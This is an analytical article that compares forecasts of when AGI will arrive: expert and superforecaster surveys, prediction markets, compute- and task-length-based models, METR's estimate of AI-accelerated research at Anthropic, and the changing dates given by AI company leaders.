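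Either way, the typical LEAP expert doesn't expect AGI to take fifty years, though many think it could. The same rough method gives about a 66% chance of AGI by 2076, and so about a one-in-three chance that it takes more than fifty years or never comes.

Participants in the wave also forecast when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. A typical expert therefore seems to expect about twenty years between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all office work.

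### When the panel settles its own question

LEAP's AGI question will be settled by the panel's own later majority opinion, with no external test. This lets the institute score the forecasts without having to write criteria in 2026 that still make sense in 2050. But panelists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and a majority could declare AGI too soon or too late. The institute has also planned survey waves only through 2028, so there may be no panel left to vote if AGI arrives in 2050.

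The earlier LEAP question about vote shares led to an error in the panel's first report. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that description. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the mistake. The pseudonymous writer titotal then worked out how far apart the two figures could be in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

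Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of declaring it if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will declare rapid progress is then 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%), well above her probability that it will occur. When the question asks for a percentage of panelists, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. For someone with similar beliefs, titotal calculates that the best answer is 35% under the institute's rule, which penalises squared errors, and 20% under a rule that penalises absolute errors.

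Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its wording but defended the question because nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the report's main findings didn't depend on it. Both points are fair, but even with the correction, we can't know how respondents understood the question when they answered.

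In a later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the institute asked people directly for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress.

The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't repeat the error, since it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

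### A fifty-year estimate from 2022

The clearest fifty-year estimate from practised forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast alone and in teams, exchanged arguments, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

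One question asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on machine superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The table below shows the median answers listed by Hadshar. Its last column adds the year in which a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures reaches 50%.

| Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | about 2077 |
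| All experts (12–15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | about 2056 |
| AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% | about 2055 |

The superforecasters' median was thus about 55 years away. The experts expected a much shorter wait, though there were few of them.

In the same tournament, the superforecasters also predicted a shorter wait for "advanced AI", with a median date of 2060 and a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts gave 2046. 80,000 Hours describes this as the event in Metaculus's harder question, but the tournament asked for an AI system that could learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, while Metaculus asks for one that can assemble a model car. The tournament's version therefore needs no robotics, so comparing the two dates understates the superforecasters' caution.

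A third wording of the question gave a much later date. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070. The question defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Interpolating the Bostrom answers gives 42% for the same year. The survey offered no rewards and included many people who hadn't answered the Bostrom question, but the stricter definition probably explains much of the difference. Superforecasters also gave only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Many evidently expected Bostrom to recognise AGI but didn't expect AGI to transform the economy.

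In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave earlier dates. Their conditional median was 2047, and if their curve is shaped like the experts', their unconditional median would be about 2054. The definitions differ, and some of the forecasters may too, so the shift from 2077 is only approximate. Still, anyone who cites superforecasters for a fifty-year wait is relying on forecasts made before ChatGPT.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

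Superforecasters earned the name on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Such questions give quick feedback and often have many precedents, so a forecaster can do well by checking the record, such as how often leaders lose office within a year or how often ceasefires hold, and adjusting carefully from there. AGI has no direct precedent, and nobody has received feedback on a fifty-year forecast of it. Hadshar's account of the tournament, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, also notes that no one had evaluated superforecasters over such a period.

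Some skill at short-range questions could still carry over to forecasting AGI. A person used to checking base rates and admitting uncertainty is less likely to overreact to one impressive demonstration, but forecasters with these habits can still reach very different dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an excellent record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Straight-line interpolation puts its median at about 2042, some 35 years before that of the tournament's superforecasters. Samotsvety's test was a demanding conversation with an expert-assisted human opponent, which may be easier than convincing Bostrom. Its members knew more about AI, but they were also more likely to have joined because they thought AI important. Both groups were good at short-range questions, so we can't use that skill to decide which to believe.

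The tournament's own results give no reason to prefer superforecasters to experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute hopes to learn in 2030 whether the most accurate people over three years will also be the most accurate over eight, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

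In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests than people who expected it later. Checking those predictions may not show whose date is right. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to how well AI can do real work.

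### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 40 cents, traders commonly read the price as a 40% probability. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which should encourage them to correct a bad price.

TechBullion (2026), a business news site, reports that the exchange Kalshi priced OpenAI's chance of achieving AGI by 2030 at 40% in January 2026. The following month, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which suggests about a one-third chance that at least one developer will achieve it by the end of 2030. One company can't be more likely to succeed than all of them together, so the two platforms must be using different tests for AGI, or one of the figures is wrong.

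Distant dates are especially hard for markets because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within five years, and a trader is certain that it won't. She can bet against it and collect $1 at the end. But if savings earn 4% a year, a dollar in five years is worth 82 cents now, so she won't pay more than that for the bet. The contract can therefore stay at 18 cents even if everyone thinks the event impossible. With a fifty-year contract, the dollar is worth only 14 cents now, so the price could stay as high as 86 cents. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes, but traders must still trust it to survive for decades and to judge correctly whether AGI has arrived.

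Traders in play-money markets don't lose interest on their stakes, but they also have much less incentive to forecast accurately. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market that copies the Metaculus criteria, gave an expected year of about 2036 in April 2026. The Metaculus figure that February was 2033. Manifold reports a mean and Metaculus a median, so the same probability distribution could produce both figures if it has a long tail of late dates.

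## How models extrapolate from computing power and task length

The main models for forecasting AGI start from one of two measurable quantities, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems or the length of the tasks those systems can complete. Unlike a panelist or trader, who can give a date without explaining it, someone who builds a model has to write down the assumptions, so other people can change one and see how far the date moves.

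### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known model that extrapolates from computing power. It estimates when a developer could first afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so she took reference points, or "anchors", from biology. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, it performs 10²⁴ over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That is one estimate of the computation needed to produce a competent adult. But evolution had to produce the brain first, and Cotra estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons had performed about 10⁴¹ operations.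 She gave most weight to anchors between these extremes. For these, she assumed a neural network that needs roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated how much practice it would need.

To project the cost, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's GDP. If algorithms halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, the computation a developer can afford, measured by what 2020 algorithms would need, doubles 1.3 times a year (1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2). Each tenfold increase in the requirement adds 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by 2.6 years, or by about four once spending stops growing. A requirement of 10⁴¹ therefore delays the date by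 at least 44 years compared with 10²⁴.

According to Hadshar, the model gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median estimate for transformative AI was 2050, then thirty years away.

Much of that wait came from the assumption about how long a system must work before it gets feedback. A system that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once. If it had to learn from whole projects, each piece of feedback would take far more computation. In Cotra's model, making feedback a thousand times slower means training takes a thousand times more computation, which adds about eight to twelve years.

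The economic inputs matter just as much. Hadshar reran the model with some of the superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament, leaving Cotra's estimate of the computation needed unchanged. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the chance by 2100 fell from 78% to 61%. The new median, by linear interpolation, is about 2087. Two people who agree on how much computation is needed to train transformative AI could therefore disagree by more than thirty years about when it will arrive, because they expect different prices, budgets or algorithmic progress.

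In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, a less demanding requirement than her earlier one. She also thought quick feedback might be sufficient to train such AI. Continued progress from larger models also influenced her.

Cotra distinguished between when the technology would become affordable and when it would arrive. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of arrival within the first few years, since developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. She expected it to underestimate the chance of arrival by distant dates, since by then someone would probably have found a different route. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she couldn't tell which error would be larger.

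Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models of this kind now fall in the 2030s. Few people outside the groups that build the most influential models have tested them, so Sarma and colleagues want independent tests like those done on climate models.

### Extrapolating from task length

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can already do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

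The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI takes. It also puts weak and strong systems on one scale, which ordinary tests can't do for long because AI systems soon get nearly everything right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR had to combine three sets of tasks to cover six years of models. The easiest took a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest took experts eight hours.

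If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time until they reach a chosen target is

years = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × doubling time in years

The best 80% horizon on METR's chart in May 2026 was about 3.1 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working year in 37 months, in mid-2029. If it doubles every seven months, the rate METR first measured for the years since 2019, it would take 65 months, until late 2031.

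| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Year at 4 months per doubling | Year at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.7 | 2028 | 2029 |
| One working year | 9.3 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Ten working years | 12.7 | 2030 | 2033 |
| A hundred working years | 16.0 | 2031 | 2035 |

Raising the target from one working year to a hundred delays the date by only two to four years. For a year-long horizon to be fifty years away, each doubling would have to take about 64 months, nine times as long as at the slower rate in the table. Alternatively, the first doubling could take four months and each later one a little over 60% longer than the one before. Anyone who estimates fifty years therefore has to assume either that the trend will slow drastically or that horizons are a poor measure of progress towards AGI.

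### What the calculation leaves out

The horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR chooses. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's set, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, one that is three times shorter would delay the forecast date by only about six months, provided the ratio stays the same.

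But progress on ordinary work could also be slower. If the horizon for that work is a third as long and doubles only once a year, it would reach a working year in 2037. A writer at Redwood Research sees no sign that the gap is growing quickly, but had expected the advantage on easily checked tasks to be about fourfold, and it turned out to be twentyfold.

The required success rate could affect the forecasts more than the target task length. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If METR's curve kept its shape at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. Requiring 99% instead of 80% would then add eight doublings, moving the forecast dates for tasks that take a working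 year from 2029 to 2032 and from 2031 to 2036. These dates are only a rough guide, since METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% success rate. The required reliability also varies by job. Programming can tolerate more failures than surgery because a programmer can fix a program and run it again.

METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. Employees often have to find out what their employer wants, work with other people, and discover mistakes that nobody points out. A system that could do a year of well-specified programming might still be bad at managing a project and know little about other professions. In 2025, when commentators took METR's trend to mean AGI within five years, Second Thoughts objected that the trend was little evidence about AGI. The objection still applies to anyone who treats a year-long software horizon as AGI.

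METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Going from 16 to 2,000 hours takes another seven doublings, which nobody can observe until someone builds much longer tasks. These are expensive to build because METR has to pay skilled people to complete them. The trend could slow down or speed up without the change showing clearly on METR's chart.

### The AI Futures Model

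The simple formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, built a three-stage model in which it does.

In the first stage, AI takes over programming. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project uses METR's horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) the Automated Coder would require.

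In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the right lessons from them. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

In the third stage, AI systems improve their successors with little human help. The main milestone here is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, which only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile.

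A user of the model sets the current doubling time, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether later doublings will be easier or harder. The user also sets how much AI already speeds up programming and how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters give a range of values for each parameter, simulate many possible futures and report the median date.

In this feedback loop, better AI does more of the research, which produces still better AI sooner. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes 40% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling also raises the effort available by 50%, the next one takes 7% less time (1.4 ÷ 1.5 = 0.93), and progress speeds up. If it raises the effort available by only 30%, the next one takes 8% more time, and progress slows even though AI is helping.

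Small differences of this kind add up. In the earlier calculation, 9.3 doublings of four months each led to mid-2029. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the date would be mid-2028. If each took 10% more, it would be early 2031. In the accelerating case, any number of doublings would fit within 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), which is why models with strong feedback can produce an "intelligence explosion". In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or ideas would limit this growth at some point, and the forecast depends heavily on when.

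The group has revised its dates three times in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | – |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| 10 November 2026 | – | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

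*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision. METR had published an improved set of tasks, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the simple formula, the lower target brings his forecast forward by about six months. The shorter doubling time brings it forward by more than a year, so measured progress probably accounts for most of his revision and a change in his judgement for the rest.

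In August the group improved the model and its evidence, but its forecast dates hardly changed. The revision of 10 November was much larger. In that revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

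They used several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about the parameters.
- Extending the growth in staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027.
- Extending the growth in AI's help to researchers for each point gained on a capability index gives July or December 2027.
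- A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the feedback.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and took their median date. When they also required a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later, because AI's contribution would then be growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had kept.

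These methods aren't independent, since several use data from the same company. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models influenced the forecast most. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

### The estimate from inside Anthropic

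METR published that estimate on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about fifteen of the company's employees. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted, so readers can check only part of the argument.

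*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's main findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.9 figure also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. thezvi acknowledges that someone who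 looked only at released models could argue for a single jump in early 2026 rather than a lasting change in pace.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more reasons METR gave for thinking the figure might be too high. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on other tasks, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

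METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. METR couldn't watch the same company work without AI, so it inferred the effect from interviews, usage data and the weakness of other explanations. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. People still directed the research, and AI assisted them.

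Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. This fits a calculation in which AI supplies 80% of the doublings in speed (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation converts METR's lower figure of 1.3 to 1.2 and its upper figure of 3 to 2.4. All three results depend on the 80% guess, so the real uncertainty is wider than the range from 1.2 to 2.4.

The range makes a large difference to a forecast for 2027. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in mid-2029. If their growth sped up by the same factor as Anthropic's index, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in autumn 2028 at 1.3 times the old pace, at the end of 2027 at twice the pace, and in mid-2027 at three times. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is plausible if METR's central estimate is right and the pace holds or increases, but much less so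 near the lower end of the range.

The February 2027 date deserves even less confidence. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Such a surprise may mean that the model was wrong or the new estimate is too high. Keeping only the simulations that match the estimate assumes that it isn't too high. In those simulations, AI also typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI still couldn't make major contributions alone.

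Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his reply, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. He also promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

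### How strong the feedback is

Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold, and in September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The numbers behind the August statement were very close to METR's, although both statements seem to contradict METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. A company whose research had sped up by a factor of 1.9 could truthfully deny a twofold acceleration, so such a denial is little evidence that feedback is weak.

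In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

There is better evidence that some of the acceleration has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress without starting a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played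 a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, though it believes AI's share has grown since.

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

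The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on the company's messaging system. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

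Even an accurate figure for productivity would overstate the effect on progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so that quadrupling labour alone doubles the pace. Doubling researchers' productivity would then make progress 1.4 times as fast, and making it 1.7 times as fast would take almost three times the productivity. Twelve times the productivity would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's entire range. Either the staff overestimate their gains or extra labour helps even less than this example assumes.

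This helps explain how AI can be very useful to researchers without causing an explosion. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged earlier in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly. After METR's November report, he extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures, which pointed to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. Both estimates could be right if AI's contribution has grown quickly since the first, but the second depends on that growth continuing.

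The writer Ramez Naam asked in September 2026 where the promised intelligence explosion was, arguing that scores on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while other test scores kept rising. His evidence is older than METR's and concerns a different company, but it is still a reason not to assume that AI will improve as much at research as it does on well-specified tasks.

A stronger test would use results from outside the companies. In a METR note from August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such records don't depend on staff opinions or an AI company's choice of tests. But they can lag behind the technology, and a rise in discoveries would show only that AI helps research. To show that the process could sustain itself, researchers would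 also need to know how quickly further improvements become harder to find, an economic question that Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill have written about separately.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development have changed quickly. An earlier grading of *AI 2027*, quoted in a comment on Second Thoughts, put the speedup at 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. The change reflects both real progress and the difficulty of measuring the speedup. Even if the speedup is negligible, the time-horizon calculation gives dates around 2029 to 2031, so a weak speedup alone can't justify a fifty-year estimate.

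## Dates given by individual experts, and why published dates differ

The most widely reported dates for AGI are often the hardest to interpret, because a chief executive answering a question on stage doesn't have to write down assumptions the way someone building a forecasting model does. Some dates are based on what the speaker has seen inside a company, some on a trend extended by eye, and some on a list of abilities that AI still lacks. Few come with a definition of AGI, and even fewer with a probability.

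It can be hard to tell when even careful researchers expect AGI. In March 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends", as the podcaster Rob Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Someone could agree and still expect AGI in 2045, because Christiano was describing what the trends allow, not what he thought most likely.

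### How Demis Hassabis's date moved

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until a change of role announced in August 2026. In December 2025 he put AGI "5 to 10 years away", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He guessed that it would take one or two more breakthroughs as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 possible. By October his estimate was two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* converts to 2028 or 2029.

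Counted from the month he gave each one, his December range ran from late 2030 to late 2035, and his October range from late 2028 to late 2029. The early end moved about two years earlier and the late end six years earlier. Most of the change is that he no longer mentions the slower outcomes.

It's hard to tell how confident Hassabis is. In June 2025 he put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at perhaps 50%, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, which left an even chance that it would take longer than ten years. In December he repeated "5 to 10 years" without the 50%, which made it sound like a range that AGI's arrival should fall within. "Two to three years" could likewise mean that AGI will almost certainly exist by the end of 2029, or only that it has an even chance of existing by then.

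In April 2026, Hassabis said that AGI had a "very good chance" of arriving within five years and that DeepMind was roughly on track with his co-founder Shane Legg's 2010 prediction that it would take twenty years (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). In May 2023, he told an audience that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*).

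In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he listed his reasons: continual learning (learning from experience after training ends), better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can consider at once, and better long-term planning. Turning this list into a date requires an estimate of how long each item will take, and the date also depends on how many items are needed. Suppose that each breakthrough has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, that the chance per year stays constant, and that the breakthroughs are independent. If AGI needs one of them, the median wait is three years. If it needs two, the chance of having both within three years is 25%, and the median wait is a little over five years. The vagueness of "one or two" could therefore explain much of the gap between his December and October dates.

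The list hardly changed in the first months of 2026. In April, Hassabis still named continual learning, memory, planning and consistency. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Wiblin thinks agents became useful in late 2025 without any visible progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Perhaps some items on such lists were never necessary, though an agent can be useful for programming and still fall well short of AGI.

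Hassabis may also have changed his definition. In January he required every human cognitive ability, "and I mean all", including the creativity to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He then added physical skill, which he thought AI was far from achieving. Marcus prints the full answer in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Press accounts of the October interview mention only cognition. If he has dropped the physical requirement, part of the shift in his forecast comes from using a definition that is easier to meet.

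He illustrates the cognitive part with an "Einstein Test", reported in two versions. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a system that is trained only on what people knew in 1911 and has to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (Exame, 2026) describes one that has knowledge up to 1901 and must reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Either version requires more originality than the Metaculus criteria do.

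### Other leaders and researchers

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given dates for both AGI and superintelligence, which means AI well beyond human ability. In February 2026 he said that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*, but NDTV reported the remark as a forecast of AGI by 2028. In August he told *TIME* that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026).

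OpenAI officially defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Testing whether a system meets that definition would require evidence from many occupations, which nobody could gather in four months. Altman's August forecast is about what he will call a system, so he can make it come true himself. At the start of December he claimed that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). A system could be that clever at science and still fail at much ordinary work.

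Altman's colleagues at OpenAI prefer to estimate their progress rather than give a date. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World, and Mark Chen, who leads research, said about 80% in August. These figures describe progress, not probability, and they imply a date only if we also know how fast the work is going. OpenAI began in December 2015. If it had done 80% of the work at a steady pace by August 2026, the remaining 20% would take until spring 2029. Altman must expect the remaining work to go much faster.

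Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means 2027 or early 2028. FutureSearch found that during 2025 he changed his forecast to a later date, but newspapers were still quoting 2027 in spring 2026.

An old quotation can be more misleading when it gives no year. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI "smarter than the smartest human" by the next year or within two years, so by 2026 at the latest. NDTV repeated this in May 2026 and summarized it as Musk expecting AGI "possibly within the next two years", which a reader would take to mean by 2028.

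Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AGI already exists. He had in mind an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is popular for a while and then "kind of dies away". R&D World reports that he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Most people who expect AGI in 2030 or 2050 could accept both claims without changing their dates.

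Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that a "powerful alien tool" had arrived and that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view of programming agents, but he gave no new date in December, so we can't say how much his ten-year estimate has changed.

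The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions from October 2026. Eight describe checkable events, such as a payment network's new rule on purchases made by AI agents. The ninth is, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition or probability. A grader who used Huang's definition could mark it correct today, while one who used Hassabis's could mark it wrong even if AI had taken over most office work.

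The table orders the current forecasts roughly by date. It leaves out Musk's, which is too old.

| Source | Month | Event forecast | Median or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Spring 2026 | An agent that builds a briefly successful billion-dollar app | Already here |
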